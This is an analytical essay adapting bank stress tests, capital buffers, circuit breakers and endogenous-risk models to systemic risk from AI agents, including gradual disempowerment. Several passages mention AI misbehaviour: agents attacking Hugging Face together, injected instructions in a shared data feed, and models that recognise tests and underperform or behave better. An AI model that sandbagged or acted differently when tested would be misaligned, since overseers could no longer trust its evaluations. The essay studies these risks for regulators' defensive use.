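For AI, a reverse test could begin with a map of what a service needs. A hospital's booking agent, for example, might need a database, a login system, and either of two AI models. It would stop if it lost the database, the login system, or both models. If both models run on the same cloud provider, losing that provider would also stop the agent. A computer can search such a map for the smallest sets of losses that cause a failure. With 30 components, there are 435 pairs and 4,060 sets of three to check.

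The advantage is that nobody has to list the causes of a failure. A cloud provider may stop service because of a fire, a hacker, a bad update or an unpaid bill, and no list of these would be complete. The components a service depends on are much easier to list, and the response to losing one may be similar whatever the cause.

The report to the G7 calls reverse stress testing particularly powerful for finding unknown vulnerabilities. The method can find unexpected combinations, but not a dependency that is missing from the map. It also works less well for faults that leave a service running. If a model starts approving fraudulent invoices, every component still appears to work, so the tester would have to define wrong answers as a failure and know how they pass from one agent to another.

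### Britain's plans for AI stress tests

In January 2026 the Treasury Committee, the MPs who scrutinise Britain's financial authorities, recommended that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority run AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for market shocks caused by AI. It also accused the authorities of waiting to see what happened.

Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, replied on 1 April in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. She rejected the charge that the Bank was waiting and agreed that stress tests were valuable for understanding AI, but did not commit the Bank to a separate AI test. Instead, the Bank would study a range of economic outcomes from AI investment for use in its wider stress testing, and add AI scenarios to its cyber and operational tests. It was also working with foreign counterparts to simulate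 AI agents that trade in financial markets, to learn when they would herd (all buy or sell together).

These simulations could vary the agents' models, instructions and information one at a time, which real markets don't allow. Breeden said the work might also examine how to write the agents' objectives to take account of public policy. But simulations cannot measure how many firms use such agents or how much money the agents control. They could also miss the cause of mass selling if they leave out features of real trading, such as the automatic safety rules that caused most of it among Kohli's savings agents.

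The Bank of England uses operational tests to examine how firms would cope if a service stopped working. Its *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* for 2026 began in April with a scenario in which a cloud provider and other suppliers fail. The Bank plans to publish its findings in summer 2027. Participation is voluntary, and firms outside the Bank's authority can join as observers and advisers, which might be a way to include the technology suppliers.

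In November the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warned that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control AI agents, individually and in groups. It also said that AI was making the financial system more interconnected through shared technologies and providers. Milliken and Seers's Reuters article on the report, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, adds that the Bank cited recent outages at Microsoft's and Google's cloud services as a reason not to rely on one supplier.

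Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank will include a frontier AI scenario in its 2027 operational test. The main concern is that the most capable models will help attackers. In a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, 88% of responding firms expected the cyber abilities of these models to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years. In a separate exercise planned for December 2026, the authorities were to practise coordinating during several such incidents at once.

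The Bank is running a second system-wide exercise, on private markets, which include loans and investments that don't trade on an exchange. The exercise's scenario includes a fall in the value of AI companies, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026), a Bloomberg report from October. The Bank was also considering AI as one option for its next system-wide exercise but had not yet decided.

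| Exercise | What it should measure | What it will probably leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations of trading agents | When simulated agents make the same trades | How many real firms use such agents, and what they hold |
| 2026 operational test | How firms respond to and recover from the loss of a cloud provider | AI systems that keep running but give wrong answers |
| 2027 operational test | How firms and the sector cope with AI-related cyber incidents | Herding in markets, and errors that firms' own agents pass on |
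| Private-markets exercise | What a global downturn, with a fall in AI valuations, does to credit | Faults in AI systems |

The right-hand column is a judgement based on the published descriptions. The Bank may widen the tests, but none currently covers the group behaviour of agents outside trading that it warned about in November.

An older test is closer to the AI case. In 2022 the Bank asked firms that run or use a British retail payments scheme to work out what would happen if the payment data became corrupted. Firms cannot simply switch to a backup in that case, because the backup may hold the same bad data. The test found that firms should plan both to make payments in other ways and to limit the harm, for example by giving customers credit. A firm whose AI agents have been misreading invoices for a week would face much the same problem.

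### Ten firms and one fallback

A system-wide AI test would need to check whether firms' backup plans can all work at once. In a small example, ten payment firms all use provider A's model to check payments for fraud, and each has a contract to switch to provider B if A fails, but B has spare capacity for only three of them.

A supervisor who tests the first firm alone finds that B has room for it, so the firm passes. The other nine pass for the same reason. But if A fails, all ten switch to B, which can take only three, and the other seven have to stop processing payments. Each separate test assumed that the other nine firms were still running on A, even though the scenario was that A had failed.

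| Part of the test | Contents |
|---|---|
| Scenario | A stops for two days from the start of a working day, and nobody knows why |
| Data from the firms | How much they use A, which uses are essential, how long they can manage without it, and where they would go instead |
| Data from the providers | B's spare capacity at its busiest hour, how it would share it out, and whether B depends on anything that A also uses |
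| Feedback round | The supervisor adds up the demand on B, tells the firms how much is available, and asks what they would do next |
| Output | How many firms and how many essential payments stop, hour by hour, and which shared resource runs out first |

A supervisor could measure how long a firm can manage by borrowing from tests of banks' cash. Hałaj describes the *survival period*, which ends on the first day that a bank's withdrawals exceed the money it can raise. A payment firm's would end in the first hour that its backlog of unchecked payments exceeds what its staff can handle. If every firm could last two days, the shortage at B would do little harm.

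Now suppose the supervisor tells the firms that B is nearly full. Three firms stay with B and get their places. Four turn to provider C, which has room for two. The other three plan to check payments by hand with temporary staff, but they all use the same agency, which has enough people for one of them. Four firms now fail instead of seven. The feedback round also shows that the agency is a shared dependency, which wouldn't appear in any register of technology suppliers.

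The result also depends on how B shares out its spare capacity. If B divides it evenly, each firm gets 30% of what it needs. If the firms can't operate on 30%, all ten fail. But if fraud checks on urgent payments make up less than 30% of each firm's use, and the firms can postpone everything else, none fails. Agreeing on rationing in advance could therefore reduce the failures from seven to none without any new computers.

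The firms may not keep to such an agreement. A firm that knows B has only three places has a reason to switch at the first sign of trouble, much as depositors rush to withdraw money before a bank runs out. If B accepts firms in order of arrival, a brief interruption at A could fill B with firms that did not need to move. In a third round, firms could be asked when they would switch as well as where.

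If B won't reveal its spare capacity, which is commercially sensitive, the supervisor could instead run a trial switch like the one suggested earlier for banks, with all ten firms moving a small part of their work to B at the same time. This would cost more than a questionnaire, but it would test the connections and the staff as well as the contracts.

A second scenario should leave A running but make its answers wrong. For example, A might start to approve one type of fraudulent payment. The firms would have no reason to switch, so spare capacity at B would be useless until somebody noticed. The supervisor would need to know how long each firm takes to detect the fault, and whether the firms that receive the bad payments check them with the same model. An exercise with live agents could measure this, provided the models do not recognise the test and change their behaviour.

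### Adversaries as scenarios

A recession doesn't choose its timing to hurt a particular bank, but an attacker can study a firm's defences and pick the weakest point. Nagaraj and Lee therefore replace the economic scenario with a set of possible adversaries. The tester decides which attackers to include, for example by what they can reach and how much they can spend, and then asks how much damage each could do. Written simply, the result is

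worst loss = max over *a* in *A* of *L*(*a*, *d*)

where *A* is the set of adversaries, *d* stands for the defences, and *L*(*a*, *d*) is the expected loss when adversary *a* attacks them.

This changes how much credit a firm gets for fixing one weakness. Suppose an attacker can make one attempt against the ten payment firms. Planting false instructions in a data feed that eight firms' agents read works 20% of the time, so it corrupts an average of 1.6 firms. Breaking into provider A corrupts all ten firms but works only 12% of the time, so it corrupts an average of 1.2.

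The firms then filter the feed, and the first attack works only 5% of the time. A test that used the false instructions as its fixed scenario would show expected damage falling from 1.6 firms to 0.4, a 75% improvement. But an attacker that knows about the filter will target provider A instead, which leaves expected damage at 1.2 firms, so the real improvement is 25%.

The method depends on a well-chosen set of attacks. If the set includes an attacker that can do anything, every system fails and the test can't distinguish a careful firm from a careless one. If it includes only past attacks, it repeats the mistake of basing a recession scenario on recent years. Bank supervisors also struggle to make scenarios "severe but plausible", but they have long records of recessions. Records of attacks on AI agents are much shorter, and attackers' abilities improve as the models do.

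The set of adversaries also has to include attackers inside the system, since a set of lone outside hackers would have missed the agents that attacked Hugging Face together. Accidents need a separate test, because nobody chooses the moment or the target of a faulty update like CrowdStrike's. The worst accident may do less damage than the worst attack but happen far more often, and a test that reports only the most damage any adversary could do would hide that difference.

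## Slow build-up, warning indicators and buffers

A stress test has to test for a particular failure, such as a bank running out of capital or a firm being unable to process payments, but some structural risks may never produce one. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a future in which people gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state while each AI system does what its owner asked.

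### Losing influence without a failure

Kulveit and colleagues think these institutions serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but mainly because the institutions can't yet run without people. About 60% of American GDP pays for labour and about 70% is consumer spending, so firms sell mostly to people who have money because they work. Governments need taxpayers, and rulers need soldiers and officials who will carry out their orders.

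If AI does the work better or more cheaply, institutions depend less on people. Firms that keep people in charge of decisions lose business to firms that don't. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. The institutions also affect one another, since companies can spend AI profits on lobbying for looser rules, which then raise their profits. Even a remedy such as taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income can backfire, because citizens then depend more on the state while it depends less on them.

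In the milder version of this future, people grow richer but control a shrinking share of the economy. In the harsher version, people eventually struggle to afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues consider even the milder version an enormous loss, because humanity would no longer decide how to use its resources.

The argument depends heavily on the claim that people's influence comes from their work. Pensioners do little paid work and rely on the state, yet politicians court them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners earned their claims while working, in countries whose governments still need most other adults. They compare AI-run states to states funded by natural resources, which tend to be less responsive to their citizens. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is, so early institutions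 may matter as much as how a government is funded. History can't settle the question, because no modern state has been able to function with almost none of its people contributing. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

Models of default and infection count failures or cases, and there are none if every AI system works as intended. The single-factor model starts from a failure rate, so at a rate of zero it predicts no losses, whatever the correlation. The clearing model requires a firm that can't pay its debts. A reproduction number requires cases, and a correct decision by an AI system isn't one. A modeller could instead count each handover of a job from a person to an AI system, and estimate how many further handovers it prompts among competitors. That would measure how fast AI spreads but not whether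 the spread is harmful, because a harmless and useful technology would spread in the same way.

In other accounts of gradual risk, such as *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), small disruptions weaken society until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. This pattern is closer to what bank regulators already deal with.

### Credit booms and the buffer that should grow with them

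During a credit boom, few borrowers default and the value of their collateral rises. Banks' measured risk falls, so they can lend more against the same capital. The system becomes more fragile even though each loan looks sound. When the boom ends, measured risk jumps, and regulation requires banks to hold more capital just when losses have made it hard to raise. Banks then cut lending, which deepens the slump.

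The countercyclical capital buffer, which banks build up in good times and use in bad ones, is meant to break this pattern. The Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) ties it to the credit-to-GDP gap, the difference between a country's ratio of private debt to GDP and that ratio's long-run trend. If *y*ₜ is the ratio in quarter *t*, the trend *τ*ₜ is the line that minimises

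Σ (*y*ₜ − *τ*ₜ)² + 400,000 · Σ ((*τ*ₜ₊₁ − *τ*ₜ) − (*τ*ₜ − *τ*ₜ₋₁))²

The left-hand sum keeps the trend close to the data, and the right-hand sum penalises changes in its slope. Regulators recalculate the trend each quarter from the data available at the time. If the gap is 2 percentage points or less, the guide suggests no buffer. At 10 points or more it suggests the maximum, 2.5% of risk-weighted assets. In between, it suggests

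buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) / 8

If debt is 158% of GDP and the trend is 152%, the gap is 6 points and the buffer is 1.25%. A bank with risk-weighted assets of 500 would need another 6.25 of capital.

The Committee never meant national authorities to follow the formula automatically. In an early proposal quoted in *Crisis Aftermath*, it said that a strict rule would require confidence that the indicator never gives false signals, and that nobody could have such confidence. The indicator's record supports this caution. In the United States and Spain, the gap had been above 2 points for years before 2008, but in Germany it was negative because domestic lending had been sluggish. Several German banks still needed rescuing after losses on foreign assets.

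China's credit-to-GDP gap reached nearly 30 percentage points in 2016. No banking crisis followed in the next few years, but a long property slump began in 2021. Whether the warning was false depends on how much time we allow for a crisis to follow.

The gap can also rise without any new lending. If debt is 150% of GDP, exactly on trend, and GDP falls by 10%, the ratio rises to 167% and the guide's formula gives the full buffer in the middle of a recession. Estimates of the trend are also unreliable in real time, because the latest data always affect where it seems to be heading. If regulators demand capital because of a false signal, banks may lend much less to sound borrowers.

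*The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers* defends the gap as a robust single indicator across many countries and crises, and points out that some critics misunderstand the buffer's purpose. The buffer is mainly meant to help banks survive a bust, and any restraint on the boom is a side benefit. A South African study, *Countercyclical capital buffers and real-time credit-to-GDP gap estimates*, nonetheless advises against using the gap mechanically to set the buffer.

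Britain's experience suggests that a buffer can be useful even when the indicator isn't. Britain's credit-to-GDP gap was negative throughout the late 2010s, so under the guide the buffer would have been zero, but the Bank of England had raised the buffer to 1% by the end of 2018. When the pandemic, which the gap could not have predicted, arrived in March 2020, the Bank cut the buffer to zero and said this would support up to £190 billion of lending to businesses. The Bank now aims for a buffer of about 2% in ordinary times, so that it has something to release whatever the cause of a shock.

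### An indicator for AI

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking measures such as AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and the complexity of legislation. They admit that there are few outside reference points for judging how well an institution serves people.

The fraction of decisions made by AI is probably the easiest of these indicators to understand, but it can mislead. A manager who approves every AI recommendation without reading it can be counted as a human decision-maker. And a company that uses AI for most of its decisions might cope better with suddenly losing it than a company that uses it less.

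A better indicator might be the share of decisions that AI makes and people could no longer take over. Suppose a benefits office makes 10,000 decisions a day. AI makes 4,000 of them, and staff could take over 3,500 of those if they had to, which leaves 500, or 5% of the total, that they couldn't. A year later AI makes 6,000, and the office has let some staff go, so the rest could take over only 2,500. AI's share of decisions has risen by half, from 40% to 60%, while the share that staff couldn't take over has risen sevenfold, from 5% to 35%.

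Measuring this would require drills, because managers may overestimate what their staff remember. Some companies have been forced to work this way without planning to, as when ransomware hit the aluminium maker Norsk Hydro in 2019 and it had to run some of its plants by hand. But running a factory by hand for a few weeks is easier than taking over a tax system that has relied on AI for twenty years.

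Even with a good measure of gradual disempowerment, regulators would not know where to set the warning threshold. Researchers chose thresholds of 2 and 10 points for the credit gap by looking at past banking crises in dozens of countries. A lower threshold would have caught more crises but raised more false alarms, and researchers could roughly estimate both from the historical record. Gradual disempowerment has no past cases, so any warning so far would count as a false alarm, and the threshold that best fits the record is one that never gives a warning. If disempowerment were global and permanent, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, the first case would come too late to learn from. They list the thresholds among the open research questions.

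Regulators could instead choose a threshold based on what they want to protect. For example, they might require that hospitals and tax offices can run their essential services without AI for two weeks. Like a speed limit, this would reflect a judgement about acceptable dependence, so regulators would not have to claim that disaster follows at a particular level, such as 36%. The requirement might not protect people's influence over politics or culture, which no drill can test.

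### A proposal for frontier AI

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) adapts bank buffers to the models that leading AI companies use internally. These are often the companies' most capable models, but most regulation applies only once a company releases a product. Under the proposal, companies and outside researchers would report dangerous findings to a government clearing house, which would send the reports to specialist teams with prepared responses. Three metrics would determine how strict the controls on each model are.

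Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR) estimates how much damage a model could do if it were misaligned:

ECAR = *C* · *A* · *R*

*C* is the amount of computation used to train the model, *A* is its autonomy and *R* is its reach (not the reproduction number). *A* and *R* run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous or most widely used system so far. Mehta's example is an internal research agent with a *C* of 3 × 10²⁶ operations, an *A* of 0.70 and an *R* of 0.15, which gives 3.15 × 10²⁵. Because the company has disclosed only some of the tools the agent can use, Mehta instead uses the top of the uncertainty ranges, 0.85 and 0.25. The result is 6.4 × 10²⁵, above the illustrative threshold of 5 × 10²⁵ for the strictest tier, so companies that disclose less face tighter controls.

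One weakness is that *A* and *R* are relative. If every company's agents became twice as autonomous in the same year, no agent's *A* would change. ECAR would rise only if training runs grew, so it might not show the industry-wide build-up that a macroprudential regulator wants to see. Because the factors are multiplied, a powerful model in a sealed test environment also scores almost zero. Mehta deals with this by setting a minimum value for *R* and recalculating whenever the model's reach changes.

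Cumulative Red-Team Hours (CRTH) adds up the hours that experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, weighted by their independence and by their access to the model:

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| National AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
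| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

Mehta sets an illustrative minimum of 1,000 weighted hours, so this model counts as under-tested. But the company could reach the minimum with about 1,400 more hours of testing by its own staff alone. An hour also counts the same whether the testers find nothing or discover a way to steal the model. Mehta accepts that heavy testing doesn't make a model safe, and suggests discounting hours that repeat earlier work.

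The Alignment Robustness Score (ARS) runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistently a model refuses harmful requests, follows its rules and uses its tools with restraint, both under attack and on long tasks. The example model scores 0.62, below the minimum of 0.75. Because the score is an average, it can hide a rare but terrible failure. Its reliability also depends on the test, and Mehta cites evidence that some models deliberately underperform on tests they recognise.

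None of the metrics measures whether models from different companies share a fault. Mehta covers this with a separate alert, which goes off when, for example, the same method of bypassing safeguards works on two companies' models within one reporting period. This seems the most useful part of the proposal, since no single company could see the pattern.

The controls would tighten when AI is advancing quickly and relax when progress slows. Mehta's counterpart to the credit gap is a Capability Surge Index, based on how fast ECAR is rising across the largest companies, progress on standard tests, and whether any danger thresholds have been crossed. As with the credit gap, regulators would have to explain their decisions publicly but would not have to follow the index automatically.

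The case for relaxing controls is weaker for AI than for banking. After a credit boom, borrowers repay or default on their debts, and the excess gradually disappears. When AI progress slows, existing models remain in use, and companies may continue to give them more work. Mehta's main argument for relaxing controls is the political one that rules which never loosen may not survive a change of government.

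Mehta's "buffers" are also quite unlike bank capital. In the example, the company must restrict the agent's network access, stop it from writing to the software pipeline, add no new users or tools, and pay for an independent evaluation. These controls may prevent or delay harm, but they don't absorb a loss that has already happened. Mehta recognises that AI has no balance sheet to audit, no market price that reflects doubts about a company's safety, and no lender of last resort. Ratios and tiers could therefore give false assurance. Mehta would treat the metrics as hypotheses to test in exercises, which is sensible if nobody uses them to certify a model in the meantime.

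### What carries over from bank rules

Nagaraj and Lee compare bank practice with AI agents more systematically. In their mapping, shortened here, governance methods transfer better than methods of absorbing losses.

| Bank practice | Counterpart for AI agents | Does it transfer? |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of models | Register of agents, ranked by autonomy, reach and how far their actions can be undone | Yes |
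| Separate roles for the business, the risk team and auditors | The same roles for agents | Yes |
| Independent challenge of each model | Experts who try to break the agent | Partly, because attackers adapt |
| Continuous monitoring | Records of agents' behaviour and of changes to the model underneath | Partly, because conditions change and agents may notice tests |
| Expected-loss formula | Expected-harm formula | In structure |
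| Reverse stress test | Working back from a catastrophe | Yes, and it matters more |
| Diversification | Running many agents | No, if they share a model |
| Capital | Limits and checks on what agents do | No |

Expected harm is the chance of a harmful action multiplied by its severity and its reach. The chance of at least one harmful action in *T* steps is 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*, where *h* is the chance at each step. Severity is the size of the damage multiplied by the fraction that nobody can recover.

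In banking and in AI, multiplying the averages of the three factors understates expected harm if all three get worse together. Nagaraj and Lee assume that attacks affect 3% of 12-step sessions. An attack raises *h* from 0.4% to 18%, cuts the recoverable fraction from 85% to 25%, and multiplies reach by 2.5. With those values and a $1,000 mistake, expected harm is about $7 in an ordinary session and $1,700 in an attacked one, or $58 on average. Multiplying the averages gives $13. In their own simulation, which also includes very large irreversible losses, this shortcut gave $838 instead of the true $1,775.

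### Whether anything can replace capital

Capital works as a buffer because each unit of it offsets a unit of loss. If *ρ*(*X*) is the reserve needed against a risky position *X*, adding an amount *m* of cash reduces the reserve needed to *ρ*(*X*) − *m*. Nagaraj and Lee argue that nothing offsets AI harm in this way.

One session might lose money, leak customer records and break a regulation, and there is arguably no defensible way to convert these harms into a common unit. Putting a price on each would hide a value judgement inside a constant. It would also allow a forbidden act whenever the gains exceeded its price.

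But insurers and courts routinely set such rates. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government's compensation fund paid about $7 billion to the injured and the families of the dead, averaging about $2 million per death. Many people found the calculations distasteful, but the fund could still pay. Risk weights in bank capital rules also involve value judgements. So this reason supports leaving some acts unpriced, but it doesn't show that a reserve for the rest is impossible.

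A dollar of capital covers a dollar of loss from any source, but safeguards for AI agents aren't interchangeable in this way. Staff who review an agent's actions can't replace a system that undoes them. Each extra unit of review capacity also achieves less. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, the first unit reduced the worst losses by $4,056 and the last by $589.

But banks' defences aren't fully interchangeable either. Northern Rock, a British bank, met its capital requirements in 2007 and still suffered a run, because it could not replace the short-term funding it relied on. Regulators now set separate requirements for capital and for cash that a bank can raise quickly. An AI regulator could similarly set separate minimums for review, recovery and spare capacity, though it would lose the convenience of a single number, as bank regulators already have.

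Nagaraj and Lee consider irreversibility the problem that nothing can fix. Later inflows can make up for lost money, but nobody can take back leaked data or an irrevocable payment.

The payment is a poor example, because capital covers this kind of loss. The money is gone, and the bank pays for it out of its reserve. Capital doesn't reverse bank failures either. Many economies never returned to their pre-2008 path, and life insurance pays out even though a death can't be undone. A reserve is useful if somebody is left to pay and the payment does the victims some good. This is a weaker condition than reversibility, and leaked bank details would often meet it.

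A shared compensation fund may not cover large faults that affect many companies at once. If a nuclear accident in the United States exceeds the operator's own insurance, every reactor owner contributes to a fund worth about $16 billion. This works because two reactors are unlikely to have major accidents at the same time. If AI companies set up a similar fund and their products all ran on one model, the fault that created the claims could also ruin the contributors. Gradual disempowerment would be even harder to compensate, because the people owed money would be relying on institutions that no longer needed them.

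Capital also keeps a bank open after a loss, and that function has counterparts. In her June speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) noted that deposit insurance protects customers when a bank fails financially. She asked whether a cyberattack calls for something similar, such as systems that let one bank take over another's basic functions, as Ukraine arranged in 2022, or the ability to rebuild core systems from scratch. Such spare capacity absorbs disruption without anyone having to price it.

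### Whether only prevention works

Nagaraj and Lee conclude from the lack of reversal that only prevention, such as removing an agent's ability to take the dangerous action, works against irreversible harm. They concede that this conclusion assumes checks come too late, and that it weakens if a reviewer can stop the action first.

In Nagaraj and Lee's example, even if everything else is perfectly recovered, irreversible actions leave an average loss of about $148,000 over the worst 1% of sessions, against a limit of $2,500. If reviewers block a fraction *q* of the irreversible actions, the loss falls to $148,000 × (1 − *q*). Blocking 90% leaves $14,800, which is still over the limit, but blocking 99% leaves $1,480. Banks use this kind of check when they hold large payments for a second person's approval. Nagaraj and Lee might call such a hold prevention, in which case part of the disagreement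 is about what to call it.

Their case is stronger when agents act often. In another version of their simulation, reviewers can block actions and stop nine in ten of the harmful ones they look at, but about 0.066% of sessions still end in an irreversible loss. For a company with a million sessions a year, that is about 660 losses. Whether that is tolerable depends on the kind of loss. A bank can tolerate 660 wrong payments, but probably not 660 deleted customer databases.

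### Emergency brakes and false alarms

When prevention fails, regulators can still try to stop the harm from spreading, but an emergency stop does some harm even when nothing is wrong. If a needless stop does harm *N* and a justified one does good *S*, stopping is worthwhile when the chance that the danger is real exceeds *N* / (*N* + *S*). If the good is 19 times the harm, a 5% chance is enough. Calculating this threshold doesn't require data from past crises, but somebody still has to estimate the chance that the danger is real.

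Stock markets have used circuit breakers since the crash of 1987. In the United States, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 stops share trading for 15 minutes, which happened four times in March 2020. The pause gives people time to find out what is happening, but it also stops anyone who needs cash from selling. China introduced a breaker in January 2016 that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market after 7%. The breaker closed the market twice in its first four trading days, the second time within half an hour of opening. Investors who expected a closure had rushed to sell before it, and the regulator suspended the scheme that night.

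Pausing trading in individual shares can also do damage. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges paused trading nearly 1,300 times, mostly in funds that track baskets of shares. Traders could no longer tell what many of these funds were worth, and some funds briefly sold for far less than the value of the shares they held.

Breeden suggested exploring guardrails similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, which would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. A switch that stopped only AI agents would remove buyers as well as sellers. Suppose sellers offer 100 shares, 40 of them through AI agents, and buyers want 80, 50 of them through AI agents. Buyers want 80% of the shares for sale. With the agents switched off, buyers want only 30 of the 60 shares for sale, or 50%. A switch that stopped all trading would avoid this imbalance but hurt people who had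 nothing to do with the fault.

Outside markets, the harm caused by using a kill switch depends on whether people can take over. A benefits office could tolerate a needless shutdown if its staff could take over all but 5% of decisions. If they couldn't take over 35%, even a justified shutdown would leave thousands of people without a decision each day. A slow build-up of reliance on AI can therefore make a kill switch too disruptive to use long before anyone needs it.

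Quarantine is less disruptive because it stops only some members. Epidemiologists use it for people who may have caught an infection, so most of those quarantined are usually healthy. Toronto quarantined more than 10,000 people during the SARS outbreak of 2003, when all of Canada had fewer than 500 cases.

The same happens with agents. Suppose 10 of 1,000 agents hold a false belief, and a detector catches 9 of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the others. It quarantines 59 agents, of which 50 are fine. That may be acceptable if the belief spreads quickly, since an agent doesn't suffer in isolation and can resume its work later. But quarantine also delays any agents and people waiting for those 50. It does nothing about a fault that all 1,000 agents share, and it can make evidence inaccessible, as it did for METR after the Hugging Face attack.

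## Adaptive agents: when behaviour changes in response to risk, rules and tests

Investors who rushed to sell before China's circuit breaker could close the market in January 2016 were reacting to the rule itself. Most of the methods described so far leave out such reactions, so their assumptions can fail when members of the system adapt. The single-factor model assumes a fixed correlation, the clearing model a fixed table of debts, and the basic epidemic model a fixed rate of contact. A stress test assumes that firms will behave in a crisis as they did in the test.

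### Three grades of adaptation

Some members of a system, such as the measles virus or a faulty software update, act the same way whatever happens to the rest of it.

Other members react to the state of the system. Banks sell when prices fall, and people stay at home when hospitals fill up. A program can react this way even if nobody changes its code. The selling program in the Flash Crash followed one rule all afternoon, but the rule made it sell faster when other programs traded more.

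Still other members react to being measured or regulated. For example, a bank may shrink its balance sheet on the day supervisors look at it, and an AI model may behave better when it recognises a test.

| Quantity | Members follow fixed rules | Members react to the state of the system | Members react to measurement or rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between failures | Past data can reveal it | May rise under stress, as members copy one another | Rises if everyone meets a rule in the same way |
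| Table of links | Stays the same | Members cut links to partners in trouble | Links move to places where nobody counts them |
| *R* | Falls only as members become immune | Falls as members take care, rises as they relax | Looks too low if members hide cases |
| Stress-test scenario | Losses follow from the scenario | Losses also depend on everyone's reactions | Members prepare for the scenario they expect |

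A model can include members' reactions to the state of the system, although this makes it harder to build. Reactions to measurement are a bigger problem, because members also react to the model and the test.

### What economists learned from banks and borrowers

The Lucas critique, made by the economist Robert Lucas in 1976, is that a statistical relationship estimated under one policy may not hold under another, because people's decisions depend partly on the policy they expect. In the 1960s, for example, American and British data showed lower unemployment in years of higher inflation, and some economists concluded that governments could reduce unemployment by accepting a little more inflation. But firms and workers came to expect the inflation and built it into prices and wages, and in the 1970s inflation and unemployment rose together.

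Models of mortgage default became less accurate when lenders changed how they screened borrowers. Lenders who kept their loans used to ask about things that no credit score captures, such as how secure a borrower's job was. When they began selling most of their loans to investors who looked mainly at the score, they had less reason to ask. Uday Rajan, Amit Seru and Vikrant Vig found that models fitted to the earlier period then predicted too few defaults, especially among borrowers for whom those questions had mattered most. A borrower with a score of 650, for example, was now a greater risk than before, because lenders knew that investors were relying on the score.

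This is also a case of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The score that determines how much extra capital the largest banks must hold has the same problem. A bank with a score of 240 must hold an extra 1.5% of its risk-weighted assets, while a bank with 225 needs only 1%. Suppose the first bank has 500 billion of these assets and trims its derivatives and short-term lending in the last week of December, enough to lower its score by 15 points. It then needs 2.5 billion less capital, although it was as closely tied to other institutions as before during the other 51 weeks.

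Researchers have found that large banks shrink these activities at the end of the year. In 2024 the Basel Committee proposed using averages over the year instead, and the bank in the example would then lower its score by only about 0.3 points. The trimming also makes short-term loans scarcer and more expensive in late December for firms that rely on banks for them.

Danielsson and Shin (2002), in *Endogenous risk*, distinguished between shocks that come from outside a system and shocks that the system itself generates and amplifies. They called the second type endogenous risk and argued that it does the greatest damage in financial markets. Danielsson (2024), in lecture slides also titled *Endogenous Risk*, compares it to poker, where a player's bet changes what the other players do, unlike roulette, where a bet has no effect on the wheel.

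Danielsson and Shin use the stock market crash of 1987 as a case. Many pension funds had bought "portfolio insurance", a rule for selling share futures as prices fell. The rule could protect one fund if others were willing to buy. On 19 October too many funds were selling, and the Dow Jones index fell by almost 23% in a day. The Systemic Risk Centre at the London School of Economics explains that on an ordinary day the same event leads some traders to buy and others to sell, so their reactions cancel out, but a crisis begins when they start to react alike.

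Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2010), in *Endogenous and Systemic Risk*, describe the level of risk in such a market as a fixed point, where the risk traders perceive leads them to act in ways that produce exactly that risk. Suppose prices would move by 1% a day if nobody reacted, and traders' reactions add half of whatever risk they perceive. The risk then settles at 2%, because the reactions add half of that 2% to the original 1%. If tighter risk limits make traders sell sooner, so that their reactions add 80% of the perceived risk, it settles at 5%. A risk manager who measured 2% before the change would have been correct, but could not have used that measurement to predict the effect of the tighter limits.

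Economists often illustrate this with London's Millennium Bridge, which opened in June 2000 and closed two days later because it swayed. As it moved, pedestrians adjusted their steps to keep their balance, which made it sway more. Shin (2005) notes that the wobble began only above a threshold of about 160 people, with no outward signs of trouble below it. The bridge would therefore have passed a test with 150 people. He adds that engineers have an advantage over economists because they can experiment by putting more and more people on a bridge, and nobody can do that with a banking system.

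### Epidemics in which people react

People respond to an epidemic without being told to. Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson compared businesses in neighbouring American areas with different rules in the spring of 2020. Customer traffic fell by 60 percentage points, and legal restrictions explained only 7 of them.

The basic epidemic model can include this if the contact rate falls as cases rise. Let *β* be the normal rate of infectious contact, *i* the infected share of the population, and *h* the infected share at which people halve their contacts. The contact rate at any moment is then

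*β* / (1 + *i*/*h*)

The table compares this with the fixed-contact model for a disease with an initial *R* of 2 and an average infection of five days. In the adaptive case, people halve their contacts once 2% are infected.

| | Fixed contacts | Contacts fall as cases rise |
|---|---|---|
| Share ever infected | 80% | 52% |
| Largest share infected at once | 15% | 1.6% |
| Time for cases to halve late in the outbreak | 6 days | 87 days |

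The peak is about a tenth as high, which could save a health service, but the outbreak lasts much longer. As cases fall, people start meeting one another again, which keeps the disease spreading. After the peak, each case infects about 0.96 others for months.

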